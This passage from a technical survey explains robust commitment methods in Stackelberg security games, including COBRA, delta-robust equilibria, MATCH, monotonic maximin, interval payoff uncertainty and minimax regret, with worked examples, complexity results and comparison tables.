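Pita and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption), and tested it on human subjects. They write ε instead of δ. They use the worst case only as a precaution and don't assume that the attacker cares what the defender earns.

COBRA is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning a linear program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The program chooses the commitment x together with a number A, the follower's best payoff. For each follower action j, a variable hⱼ equals 1 if the program treats j as the best response:

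0 ≤ A − F(x, j) ≤ (1 − hⱼ)M

M is large enough that the right-hand limit has no effect when hⱼ = 0. When hⱼ = 1, the shortfall A − F(x, j) must be zero. Exactly one hⱼ equals 1, so A equals the follower's true maximum.

A further variable qⱼ marks the near-best responses:

δ(1 − qⱼ) ≤ A − F(x, j) ≤ δ + (1 − qⱼ)M

If j falls short by less than δ, then qⱼ = 0 would break the left-hand inequality, so the program has to mark j. If j falls short by more than δ, the right-hand inequality stops the program from marking it. Finally, the program maximises a number γ subject to

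γ ≤ L(x, j) + (1 − qⱼ)M

for every j. This limits γ to the leader's payoff from the worst marked action and ignores the unmarked ones. If there are several types of attacker, the program repeats these constraints for each type and maximises the average of their γ values, weighted by how common each type is.

The second part of COBRA deals with attackers who have seen little of the leader's behaviour. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of events tend to treat them as equally likely, and that they move away from this belief slowly as evidence arrives. Pita and colleagues call this anchoring. If the leader has n actions and plays action i with probability xᵢ, the follower believes the probability is

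x′ᵢ = α/n + (1 − α)xᵢ

where α runs from 0 for a follower who sees the true probabilities to 1 for one who has seen nothing. If the leader plays a 80 per cent of the time and α is 0.5, the follower believes the figure is 65 per cent. COBRA uses x′ in the constraints that describe the follower's choice and keeps the true x in the leader's payoffs. Pita and colleagues preferred this to a model of Bayesian updating partly because a security force doesn't know on which days an attacker was watching.

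Anchoring is a prediction about people, and the leader can exploit it. In the small game with δ = 0 and α = 0.5, the follower believes that a has probability 0.25 + 0.5p, and it stays with d until p reaches 0.83. At that p the leader expects 3.83, more than the SSE value. But if the follower sees the true probabilities, it chooses c and the leader gets 1.83. A positive δ reduces this risk. With δ = 0.3 and the same α, the leader plays a with probability 0.63, and a follower without the bias still prefers d, though by 0.1 instead of the intended 0.3. So COBRA's guarantee is a worst-case guarantee only if α is right.

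Beck and Schmidt, in *A Robust Approach for Modeling Limited Observability in Bilevel Optimization*, avoid choosing a single α by assuming only that the commitment the follower perceives lies in a known set around the true one. But their follower knows its view is poor and chooses cautiously against the whole set, so the model doesn't describe an attacker who confidently trusts a bad sample.

In some cases, COBRA gives the same commitments as the earlier sections. When α and δ are both zero, it gives the SSE, including the favourable tie-break, because the program then marks only the tied response that is best for the leader. If δ is more than twice the follower's largest absolute payoff, every action is near-best whatever α is, and COBRA gives maximin. This condition is stricter than necessary. In the small game it requires δ above 4, but any δ above 2 is enough. In a zero-sum game with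 α = 0, COBRA gives the minimax strategy for every δ, since the follower's mistakes can only help the leader.

### What the margin costs

Gan and colleagues define a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium as the leader's best commitment against near-best responses, paired with whichever of those responses is worst for the leader. They proved that every game has one for every δ above zero. The proof depends on the strict inequality in the definition of a near-best response. If the definition also counted actions that fall exactly δ short, c would count at the even mix in the small game with δ = 0.5, and the leader's guarantee there would be 1.5. The leader could get ever closer to 3.5 by approaching the even mix from below but could never reach it, so no commitment would be the best.

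When an action gives the follower exactly δ less than its best response, COBRA's constraints allow the action to be counted as nearly best or left out, so the solution uses whichever option helps the leader. Gan and colleagues object that this makes the follower inconsistent, because it breaks ties against the leader within the set of nearly best actions but in the leader's favour at the edge of that set.

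How much the leader gives up depends on how strongly it can make the follower prefer each action. Gan and colleagues measure this with the inducibility gap, Δ, which is unrelated to the overvaluation Δ in the previous section. The gap is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has some commitment under which that action beats all the others by at least Δ. In the small game, d is ahead by 2 when the leader plays b for certain, and c is ahead by 1 when the leader plays a for certain, so the gap is 1.

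If both players' payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is less than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the SSE value V. To see why, let x* be the SSE commitment, j the response the leader wants, and y a commitment under which j is ahead by at least Δ. The leader commits to the blend

(1 − δ/Δ) x* + (δ/Δ) y.

Action j gives the follower at least as much as any other action against x*, and at least Δ more against y. Expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so against the blend, which puts weight δ/Δ on y, j is ahead by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ. This leaves j as the follower's only near-best response. The leader's payoff is then at least (1 − δ/Δ)V, because y can't give the leader less than 0. Since V is at most 1, this is at least V − δ/Δ.

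The proof uses only the lead that the leader can give to j. In the small game, j is d and the lead is 2, so for δ = 0.5 the blend is three-quarters SSE commitment and one-quarter b, which is the even mix. The general bound is much looser. After rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, δ becomes 0.25 and Δ becomes 0.5, so the bound permits a loss of half the leader's payoff range, or 1.5 points, compared with a true loss of 0.17.

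When Δ is positive, the robust value approaches the SSE value as δ shrinks, so a leader loses very little by protecting itself against tiny mistakes. The bound does not help the patrol boat that covers two equally attractive piers together, because it can never make the attacker prefer one pier to the other. A designer computing an SSE can delete any action that no rational follower would ever choose, but the robust calculation has to include that action because a person who makes mistakes may choose it.

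Optimisation researchers have applied the same margin to the leader's constraints. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) requires the constraints to hold for every nearly best decision the follower could make. An AI provider could use this to keep a service within its computing budget even if attackers choose a response that is slightly worse for them than their best one.

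### Computing the commitment

To find an SSE, the leader solves one linear program for each follower action. A robust leader must also decide which actions to leave in the near-best set, and with m follower actions there are 2ᵐ − 1 possible sets. The exact method of Gan and colleagues solves a linear program for every combination of a set, the follower's favourite action in it, and the action in it that is worst for the leader. Eight gates require 4,608 small programs, which a laptop can solve quickly, but thirty gates require about 250 billion.

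Gan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even if the leader accepts any commitment within 1/(2m) of the best value. This means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Their proof encodes the puzzle of choosing k triples from a list so that they cover 3k items exactly once. Each leader action stands for a triple. The follower has one action for each item, which gives the leader a payoff of zero. The leader can exclude that action only by putting a probability of about 1/k on the triples that contain the item. The follower also has one action for each triple, which becomes nearly best once the leader uses the triple more than a very small fraction of the time. The leader's payoff from that action is only the probability placed on the triple. The leader must therefore use each triple about 1/k of the time or hardly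 at all, so finding the best commitment solves the puzzle.

They also found an approximation algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, with an exponent that grows with the logarithm of m. It rounds the leader's probabilities to a grid. Two neighbouring commitments give the leader similar payoffs for any given response, but they may have different sets of near-best responses, so the algorithm also searches the region around each grid point. It fixes a target payoff for the leader, lists the responses that would give the leader less than the target, and uses linear programs to check whether some nearby commitment makes all of them at least δ worse for the follower than the best response. It then adjusts the target and repeats.

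This result is more theoretical than practical. With 56 guard placements, eight gates and an allowed error of a tenth of the payoff range, the grid has more than 10⁴⁸ points. Bulinski and colleagues write that robust methods of this kind "are not computable", meaning that they don't scale. That is a fair warning for large games, but the exact method handles eight gates easily. When Δ is much larger than δ, the leader can also compute an SSE and use the blend from the proof, which comes within δ/Δ of the best robust value.

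COBRA's running time depended strongly on α. In games with ten doors, three guards and eight types of attacker, COBRA did not finish within Pita and colleagues' 20-minute limit with α = 0.25, but took about five and a half minutes on average with α = 0.75. Maximin took less than a tenth of a second.

More progress has been made on a related problem, in which the leader can't observe what the follower does but can pay for outcomes, as a company does when it pays outsiders for reporting faults in its AI system. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. The algorithm considers every pair of follower actions, treating one as the follower's best action and the other as the near-best action that is worst for the leader. It solves m + 1 linear programs for each pair, where m is the number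 of follower actions, so 30 actions require about 28,000 programs.

Payments, which a patrol schedule doesn't allow, also remove the dependence on the inducibility gap. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most 2√δ − δ in any problem with payments, or 0.19 for δ = 0.01. To achieve this, the leader gives the follower an extra share √δ of the profit it would otherwise have kept. A response that greatly reduces the leader's profit then reduces the follower's payoff too, so a follower who gives up less than δ can't hurt the leader much.

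*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) shows that approximating the leader's best commitment is computationally hard when the follower evaluates risk with entropic utility, a standard exponential formula, even if the follower always chooses an exact best response. A designer who replaces the set of nearly best responses with a more detailed model of the follower may therefore still face a hard computation.

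### How large should δ be?

The theory takes δ as given. Pita and colleagues used 2.5 in games where payoffs ran from −10 to 10, which left three or four of the eight doors in the near-best set. They chose a positive value because people don't calculate precisely, and they wanted one value that would work for all four of their games and produce commitments clearly different from both the SSE and maximin. That last reason helps an experiment but has no bearing on how people behave, and they left a better method for choosing δ to future work.

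They set α to 1 for people who saw nothing and to 0 for people who were told the probabilities. For two of the games, they estimated the values in between from trial runs, which gave 0.37 and 0.54 after five observations. For the other two, they assumed 0.75 after five observations and 0.25 after twenty.

A designer who knows roughly how often an attacker will watch can do better than guess. The table shows the small game against the follower who trusts a sample of ten draws and so chooses c if a comes up at least seven times.

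| δ | Probability of a | Leader's payoff if the follower chooses d | Chance that the sample leads to c | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SSE) | 0.67 | 3.67 | 56% | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 38% | 2.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 17% | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 2% | 3.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 3.17 | under 0.1% | 3.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 0% | 3.00 |

The best δ against this follower is about 0.9. The leader loses little here by setting δ somewhat too high, but much more by setting it too low.

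A leader can also use quantal response to choose δ. Rahman and colleagues show that a logit follower with m actions chooses one worth at least δ less than the best with probability at most (m − 1)exp(−λδ). To keep this below 10 per cent with eight gates, the leader needs a δ of about 4.2/λ. Rahman and colleagues report that studies of people in security games typically find λ between 0.5 and 2, which would put δ between 2.1 and 8.5 on the payoff scale of those studies. By this bound, Pita and colleagues' 2.5 would be enough only for attackers with λ near the top of that range, although the bound is cautious and λ doesn't transfer cleanly between games.

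A designer might instead know how well attackers do on average. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study followers who learn by repeated play. They measure δ by the followers' average regret, which is how much they lose per round compared with the best fixed response. A limit on the average guarantees much less than a limit on every choice, since a follower who loses 0.01 per round on average may be losing 0.1 in a tenth of the rounds. Lin and Chen show that the leader's loss can be of the order of √δ.

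The difference is large in the small game. If the follower gives up less than 0.1 every time, the leader can guarantee itself 3.63. If the follower gives up 0.1 only on average, it can choose c occasionally, and the leader must keep c rare by increasing the follower's loss from choosing it. The best commitment then has p = 0.41, where the follower loses 0.77 each time it chooses c and can therefore choose it at most 13 per cent of the time. The leader's guaranteed average falls to 3.15.

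A behavioural model can give some of the same protection without an explicit δ. One of Rahman and colleagues' eighteen simulated attackers always chose the target that hurt the defender most among those within 0.5 of the attacker's best payoff. Against this attacker, the SSE commitment earned −78.87 instead of the predicted −77.55. A commitment optimised for a logit attacker with λ = 2 did 1.08 points better, recovering most of the loss.

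A designer with no data can still compute the guaranteed payoff for a range of δ and see how much each increase in protection lowers it. In the small game, raising δ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the guarantee by only 0.17, so a cautious leader would probably accept the reduction. But the leader should also check what happens if the human gives up more than δ. If the follower chooses c, the leader gets 1.5 at δ = 0.5, 1.33 at δ = 1, and 1 at δ = 2. All of these are below the 2 that maximin guarantees, but they don't affect the robust calculation, which rules out any response outside the set.

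## How can a leader allow for larger mistakes without assuming sabotage?

Pita and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* that under COBRA, the defender's loss can be arbitrarily large if the attacker gives up even slightly more than δ. Increasing δ eventually brings back maximin, which treats the attacker as a saboteur.

Two later methods avoid the cutoff. MATCH, which Pita and colleagues introduced in the same paper, limits the leader's loss in proportion to the size of the follower's mistake. Monotonic maximin assumes only that people don't choose worse actions more often than better ones.

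### A game with three targets

Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Monotonic Maximin*, illustrate the problem with a security game that has one guard and three targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if guarded | 7 | 10 | 2 |
| Defender's payoff if unguarded | −10 | −8 | −10 |
| Attacker's payoff if guarded | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Attacker's payoff if unguarded | 3 | 10 | 4 |

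In the SSE, the guard covers targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.15, 0.64 and 0.21. The attacker then expects 1.05 from attacking any target. At target 1, for example, this is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.85 × 3. The defender expects −7.45 from an attack on target 1, 3.51 from one on target 2 and −7.47 from one on target 3.

Under the SSE convention, the commitment is worth 3.51 to the defender. If the attacker splits evenly over the three tied targets, the defender gets −3.80, and if he picks the one worst for the defender, −7.47. Bulinski and colleagues' theorem implies that harmful ties like this are typical when the best commitment is mixed.

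A δ-robust leader with δ = 1 changes the coverage to 0.18, 0.59 and 0.23. Targets 1 and 3 are now worth exactly one point less to the attacker than target 2, so they fall outside the near-best set and the defender counts on a payoff of 2.64. But an attacker who accepts the one-point loss and strikes target 3 leaves the defender with −7.19. At first, each further point of δ lowers the payoff the defender can count on by about 0.87, and by δ = 10 the best commitment is maximin. Maximin covers the targets with probabilities 0.33, 0.20 and 0.47 and gives the defender −4.38 whichever target is attacked.

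### MATCH: tying the leader's loss to the follower's

MATCH starts from the attacker's best target, q, and the payoff γ that the defender counts on if the attacker strikes it. For every other target j, it requires

γ − Uᵈ(j) ≤ β (Uᵃ(q) − Uᵃ(j))

The left side is what the defender loses if the attacker strikes j instead of q. The bracket on the right is what the attacker loses by the same choice. The leader picks β ≥ 0 and then maximises γ. With β = 1, the defender can't lose more from a deviation than the attacker does, and with β = 2 the defender can lose up to twice as much as the attacker. The rule exempts any target that is guarded with certainty, since the defender can't protect it further.

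The SSE commitment in the three-target game breaks this rule for every β. The attacker is indifferent among the three targets, so the right side is always zero, while the left side is about 11 for targets 1 and 3. A MATCH leader therefore has to make target 2 strictly better for the attacker than the others. With β = 1, the coverage becomes 0.26, 0.40 and 0.34, and the defender gets −0.79 from an attack on target 2. If the attacker strikes target 3 instead, both players get 5.14 less, which leaves the defender with −5.93.

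Pita and colleagues show that MATCH moves from maximin towards the SSE as β increases. At β = 0, the right side of the constraint is zero, so γ can't exceed the defender's payoff at any target. Maximising γ then maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, which is −4.38 in this game. When β is very large, the constraint stops restricting targets that are even slightly worse for the attacker. It still applies to exact ties, so the defender adjusts the strategy slightly to break the tie and gets nearly the SSE value. γ is 0.55 at β = 2, 2.66 at β = 10 and 3.41 at β = 100.

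The rule also guarantees the leader an expected payoff of at least γ − βr against a follower who randomises and whose choices fall short of the best response by r on average. This suggests a way to choose β, which Pita and colleagues left to future work. A designer who can put a limit on r can try different values of β and keep the one with the highest γ − βr. Linear-programming duality implies that no other commitment has a better guarantee against followers with that average shortfall.

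In the two-by-two game, the best commitment against a follower who gives up 0.1 on average was p = 0.41, with a guaranteed average of 3.15. The MATCH rule with β = 2.58 gives the same commitment, with γ = 3.41. Subtracting 2.58 × 0.1 from γ leaves the same guarantee of 3.15.

Without a limit on r, β is hard to choose. Like λ, it depends on the units of payoff, so β = 1 has an obvious meaning only when both sides' payoffs are in the same units, such as money. Pita and colleagues used β = 1 throughout. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that MATCH with this setting had outperformed the leading behavioural model in tests with human subjects.

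Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, adds two reservations about MATCH. It assumes that the attacker sees the true probabilities, whereas COBRA can allow for poor observation. MATCH is also less robust to small deviations, which may be the more likely ones. It allows a loss of up to β times the deviation, while COBRA's guaranteed payoff doesn't fall for deviations within its margin. Pita suggests combining the two.

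### Monotonic maximin: better options at least as often

Jiang and colleagues dispense with the parameter. They assume that if action i gives the follower at least as much as action j, the follower chooses i with at least as high a probability:

F(x, i) ≥ F(x, j) implies qᵢ ≥ qⱼ

Actions that give the follower the same expected payoff must therefore have equal probabilities. The leader picks the commitment with the highest expected payoff against the worst follower who satisfies this condition. The condition depends only on the ranking of the follower's expected payoffs, so changing the units in the follower's payoff table doesn't change the leader's choice.

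The assumption covers a large family of behavioural models. In 2005, the economists Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed four conditions for a reasonable quantal response model, and called models that meet them regular. The conditions are that every action has some chance of being chosen, the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and a better action is more likely than a worse one. The last condition covers strict preferences. Smoothness covers ties, because the probabilities of two actions swap order as their payoffs cross, so they must be equal when the payoffs are equal.

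Every regular model, including the logit model at any λ, therefore satisfies Jiang and colleagues' assumption. A leader who uses monotonic maximin doesn't have to estimate λ or know whether the logit formula is correct. The guarantee also covers a population whose members have different values of λ, because the average of monotonic followers is also monotonic.

Among monotonic followers, the worst for the leader is one who chooses evenly among its K best actions, for some K. Suppose a follower chooses its best, second-best and third-best actions 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. This is the same as picking the best action 30 per cent of the time, choosing evenly between the best two 40 per cent of the time, and choosing evenly among all three the remaining 30 per cent. Any monotonic follower's choices can be broken down in this way, so the leader's payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs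 against followers who choose evenly among their K best actions, for different values of K. That average cannot be lower than the lowest of those payoffs.

In the three-target game, monotonic maximin sets the coverage at 0.37, 0.53 and 0.10. The attacker expects −1.85 from target 1 and 2.61 from each of the other two. The defender's payoffs are −3.66, 1.50 and −8.81. An attacker who splits evenly between targets 2 and 3 gives the defender (1.50 − 8.81)/2, or −3.66, and so does one who splits evenly over all three. No monotonic attacker can do more harm. (Jiang and colleagues give the figure as −3.65.)

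The next table compares this with the other commitments. The first payoff column assumes a rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Commitment | Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | Rational attacker | Worst monotonic attacker | Worst attacker of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | 0.15, 0.64, 0.21 | 3.51 | −3.80 | −7.47 |
| δ-robust, δ = 1 | 0.18, 0.59, 0.23 | 2.64 | −3.86 | −7.19 |
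| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.26, 0.40, 0.34 | −0.79 | −4.10 | −5.93 |
| Monotonic maximin | 0.37, 0.53, 0.10 | 1.50 | −3.66 | −8.81 |
| Maximin | 0.33, 0.20, 0.47 | −4.38 | −4.38 | −4.38 |

Monotonic maximin does only 0.15 better than the SSE against the worst monotonic attacker, and two points worse against a rational one. It is also the worst of the five commitments against an attacker who only wants to do damage. MATCH protects best against such an attacker after maximin, but it gives the leader a much lower payoff if the attacker turns out to be rational.

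In a zero-sum game, monotonic maximin and maximin coincide, because a follower who always plays a best response (splitting evenly over ties) is monotonic and already harms the leader as much as possible.

### Is the assumption too weak or too strong?

One objection is that monotonicity allows too much. Goeree and Louis built a general theory of games on the same idea in *M Equilibrium* (2018), which requires better options to be chosen more often without specifying by how much. *S Equilibrium* (2023) objects that the resulting sets of choices can be unrealistically large even in simple games, partly because they include random behaviour. In the three-target game, an attacker who picks a target at random produces every figure in the "worst monotonic attacker" column. A designer who is sure that attackers pay some attention to the payoffs is therefore guarding against an attacker they have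 already ruled out.

Adding the other three conditions for regular models wouldn't improve the leader's worst-case guarantee. Jiang and colleagues proved that for any commitment, some regular model comes arbitrarily close to the worst monotonic follower. In their construction, the follower picks a set of K actions, favouring sets with high total payoffs, then chooses one of them uniformly at random. As the preference for better sets grows stronger, the follower's behaviour approaches a uniform choice among the K best actions. To narrow the range of possible followers, the designer needs evidence about how strongly people respond to payoffs, which means fitting a behavioural model.

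There is also evidence that the assumption is too strong. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) cites work by Velez and Brown, who found violations in experimental data from second-price auctions and the pivotal mechanism. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The pivotal mechanism is a method of making group decisions from people's stated valuations. The paper suggests relying only on conclusions that hold under weaker versions of monotonicity, which keep some positive link between payoffs and choices.

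The assumption that the attacker splits evenly between tied actions is a more serious weakness for a defender. Monotonic maximin leaves targets 2 and 3 tied in the three-target game, so the guarantee of −3.66 depends on the attacker choosing them equally often. If an unguarded target 3 is worth 4.1 to the attacker instead of 4, it becomes his best target, and a rational attacker will strike it every time, leaving the defender with −8.81.

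The defender can fix this by changing the coverage to 0.37, 0.49 and 0.14. Target 2 is then a full point better for the attacker than target 3, and the guarantee against monotonic attackers falls only to −3.73. It seems sensible to add a margin like this whenever monotonic maximin produces a tie, although Jiang and colleagues don't do so.

A margin won't help if the attacker cares about something other than expected payoff. Bulinski and colleagues study "satisfaction games", in which the follower maximises the chance of reaching an acceptable payoff. An attacker who is content with any successful attack will strike the least guarded target, which is target 3 under monotonic maximin, with or without the margin. Bulinski and colleagues show that a leader who can count on favourable ties can do worse against this kind of follower, which disproves an earlier conjecture, but never does worse when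 the leader's best commitment is pure. The three-target game is another counterexample to the conjecture, since the most the defender can hope for falls from 3.51 to −2.

### What the methods cost to compute

Monotonic maximin is the slowest of these methods to compute in small games, because the set of monotonic followers depends on how the follower's actions rank under the leader's commitment. For a fixed ranking, a linear program finds the best commitment, but the number of possible rankings grows from six with three targets to 40,320 with eight gates. Jiang and colleagues avoid listing them by using a single mixed-integer program, with a 0–1 variable for each pair of actions to record which is better. Solving it still took 446 seconds on average with ten targets and three guards.

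They also propose a version that needs less computation, top-monotonic maximin, which assumes only that the follower chooses a best response at least as often as any other action. The leader then solves one linear program for each possible best response, and games with 70 targets took less than two seconds to solve. The weaker assumption allows more kinds of follower behavior, so the guarantee can be lower. In the three-target game the guarantee is the same, because only target 1 ranks below the tied pair. Designers can also choose an intermediate assumption by ranking only the best two or three actions.

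| Method | What it assumes about the follower | What the leader can count on | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSE | Plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour | The SSE value, but only if both assumptions hold | One linear program per follower action |
| δ-robust equilibrium | Gives up less than δ | The worst payoff within the near-best set, and nothing outside it | NP-hard; the exact method is exponential in the number of actions |
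| MATCH | Sets no limit on mistakes | γ minus β times the follower's loss | Mixed-integer program; 0.1 seconds for ten targets |
| Monotonic maximin | Never chooses a worse action more often than a better one, and splits ties evenly | The lowest average payoff over the follower's K best actions, for any K | Mixed-integer program; 446 seconds for ten targets |
| Top-monotonic maximin | Chooses each best response at least as often as any other action | At most the monotonic maximin value | One linear program per follower action; 0.19 seconds for ten targets |
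| Maximin | Nothing | The maximin value | One linear program; 0.02 seconds for ten targets |

Jiang and colleagues tested monotonic maximin on randomly generated games. With six targets, three guards and no correlation between the two sides' payoffs, it averaged 0.37 against the worst monotonic attacker. The best of several logit-based commitments averaged 0.10, the SSE 0.03, MATCH 0.01 and maximin −0.03. Monotonic maximin had to score highest because it is defined as the best commitment against that attacker, but the comparison is useful for showing the size of the gap, which shrank as the games came closer to zero-sum.

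In a fairer test, they added small random errors to the attacker's payoffs without telling the defender, so the attacker responded monotonically to payoffs that the defender had slightly wrong. Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10. When the errors had standard deviations between 0.01 and 0.10, monotonic maximin still came first, but with a smaller lead. With larger errors, it no longer had a significant advantage.

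## What if the leader does not know what people want?

The methods in the last two sections start from a table of the follower's payoffs. They tolerate errors in the table, but one badly wrong payoff can force a δ-robust leader back to maximin. A designer who knows which payoffs are doubtful, and by how much, can do better.

Suppose the designer knows every payoff in the small game except the follower's payoff at (b, d), which is some v between 1 and 2. If the leader plays a with probability p, the follower expects p from c and v(1 − p) from d, so it chooses d as long as p is at most v/(1 + v). This threshold is 1/2 if v = 1 and 2/3 if v = 2. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) opens with the v = 1 version, where the SSE value is 3.5 instead of 3.67.

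### A prior over types

A Bayesian leader treats the follower as one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and assigns each type a probability. These probabilities are the leader's prior. The leader picks the commitment that gives it the highest average payoff across the types, weighted by the prior.

Suppose v is either 1 or 2, and the leader thinks it is 1 with probability π. The even mix earns 3.5 from both types. Playing a with probability 2/3 earns 3.67 from the v = 2 type but only 1.67 from the v = 1 type, for an average of 3.67 − 2π. That beats 3.5 only if π is below 1/12, so a leader who is 90 per cent sure that v is 2 should still play the even mix. The even mix is also best if every value between 1 and 2 is equally likely. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to the leader's payoff but makes about 4 per cent of followers switch to c, which lowers the payoff by 0.08.

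For a new kind of attack, the designer may have no data for estimating the prior. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* cites a compromise called distributionally robust commitment, in which the leader protects itself against a set of priors. If the designer knows only that π is between 5 and 15 per cent, playing a with probability 2/3 might earn as little as 3.37 on average, so a cautious leader would again play the even mix.

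Adding types also makes the computation much harder. With one type, the leader solves one linear program per follower action. With ten types and eight gates, there are about a billion combinations of responses. Letchford and colleagues analysed a crude shortcut in which the leader picks a type at random according to the prior and plays the best commitment against it. With τ types and no negative payoffs, this earns at least 1/τ of the best possible average payoff. They proved that no polynomial-time method can do substantially better in every game unless P = NP, even if the follower has only two actions.

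The problem is even harder if the leader plans for the worst follower type on the list instead of using a prior. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish games where the leader can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 from games where it can guarantee only 0, even when the follower has just four actions.

### Payoffs within a range

A designer often has only a rough range for each payoff. The leader can then choose the commitment with the best worst-case result over those ranges. In the small game, this means playing a with probability just under 1/2. The follower then chooses d for every v between 1 and 2, so the leader gets almost 3.5. If the leader instead assumes the nominal v = 2 and plays a with probability 2/3, it may get only 1.67.

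Sometimes the leader's best worst-case commitment is one that doesn't let it predict the follower's response. In another two-by-two game from Letchford and colleagues, the leader gets 1 in two diagonally opposite cells and 0 in the other two. The follower prefers the cells where the leader gets 0, but the leader knows only that the follower's payoff in each is between 1 and 2. To be certain of the follower's response, the leader must play one row more than two-thirds of the time, which gives it at most 1/3 on average. If it plays each row half the time, it gets 1/2 on average whichever column the follower picks.

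Letchford and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment when payoffs are known only as ranges is NP-hard in general games. The problem is much easier in security games, at least when any guard can cover any target. Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, give each of the attacker's payoffs a lower and an upper limit. For any coverage, they calculate the attacker's lowest and highest possible expected payoff at each target. Let R be the largest of the lowest values. The attacker can always get at least R, so he might attack any target whose highest value is at least R, but no others. The defender chooses the coverage that maximises its worst payoff over the targets he might attack.

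In the three-target game from the last section, suppose the attacker's payoffs at unguarded targets are uncertain by half a point either way. The SSE coverage leaves all three targets tied, so the attacker might prefer any of them, and the defender is guaranteed only −7.47. If the defender instead covers the targets with probabilities 0.17, 0.61 and 0.22, target 2 is the attacker's best choice for every payoff in the ranges, and the defender is guaranteed about 2.99, roughly half a point less than the SSE value of 3.51.

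A δ-robust leader would need δ = 1 to allow for errors of half a point, which would guarantee a payoff of at least 2.64. The ranges give a better guarantee because they let the designer limit the uncertainty to the payoffs at unguarded targets. If the payoffs at guarded targets were equally uncertain, the two methods would give the same answer. Kiekintveld and colleagues describe an earlier version of the margin method as a special case of their model.

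Their algorithm tries a payoff for the defender and calculates how many guards would guarantee it. Each target needs enough coverage either to give the defender that payoff if the attacker strikes there, or to ensure that he never strikes there. The algorithm chooses whichever option needs less coverage. The second option depends on R, so the algorithm tries each target as the one that sets R. If the total coverage exceeds the number of guards available, the algorithm tries a lower payoff. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. The algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact mixed-integer program needed for games with 300.

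A defender can also use payoff ranges instead of a prior. Kiekintveld and colleagues replaced each payoff distribution with a range around its mean and compared the result with the best existing Bayesian method on random games with 15 targets and three guards. The range method did better when the payoffs were uniformly distributed and slightly worse when they followed a bell curve. A defender who used the mean payoffs and ignored the uncertainty did poorly in every case. The comparison slightly favors the range method, because the researchers tried eight range widths in each setting and kept the best.

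### Minimising regret

Planning for the worst payoffs can make a leader give up a lot to guard against one bad possibility. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) proposes minimax regret as a less cautious criterion for security games. A commitment's regret, for a given set of true payoffs, is how much more the leader could have earned by knowing those payoffs. The leader chooses the commitment with the smallest maximum regret.

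With v between 1 and 2, the two criteria lead to the same choice. Just under the even mix, the leader's regret is at most 0.17, and any higher p risks a regret of nearly 2. The criteria can lead to different choices if the designer is less sure of the follower's goals. Suppose v is either 2, as in the table, or −1, in which case the follower always chooses c.

| Probability of a | Leader's payoff if v = −1 | Leader's payoff if v = 2 | Largest regret |
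|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best worst case) | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Just under 2/3 (minimax regret) | 1.67 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

The leader loses 0.33 if v is −1 and gains 1.67 if v is 2. Most designers would probably take that trade, but minimizing the largest regret can also be reckless. If v can take any value between −1 and 2, it requires the leader to play b with certainty (setting aside the tie at v = 0). The leader then gets 1 if v is negative, half of what maximin guarantees.

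The largest regret is also an upper limit on the value of better information. In the first example, learning v exactly is worth at most 0.17 per encounter to the designer. *A Unifying Methodology for Confronting Uncertainties in Security Games* (Nguyen, 2015) describes a procedure that uses this idea to choose which payoffs a defender should investigate first. However, minimising the largest regret is a non-convex problem with no efficient exact algorithm, so Nguyen and colleagues approximate it.

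### Learning by trial

If the leader meets the same follower repeatedly, it can find v by experiment. It first plays a with probability 0.583, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3. If the follower chooses d, the threshold v/(1 + v) is at least 0.583, and if it chooses c, the threshold is at most 0.583. Either choice halves the range, and the leader next plays a with the probability at the middle of the remaining range.

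A test that overshoots the threshold loses the leader nearly two points, while knowing v gains it at most 0.17 a round, so experimenting isn't worth the risk over ten rounds. Over a thousand rounds, however, a leader who never experiments can lose 167 points compared with one who knew v from the start. A leader who makes six tests and then plays the bottom of the remaining range loses fewer than 15 points in total, whatever v is. With this method, the best number of tests and the total loss grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Researchers also use "regret" for this total loss, and they call a learning method no-regret if its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

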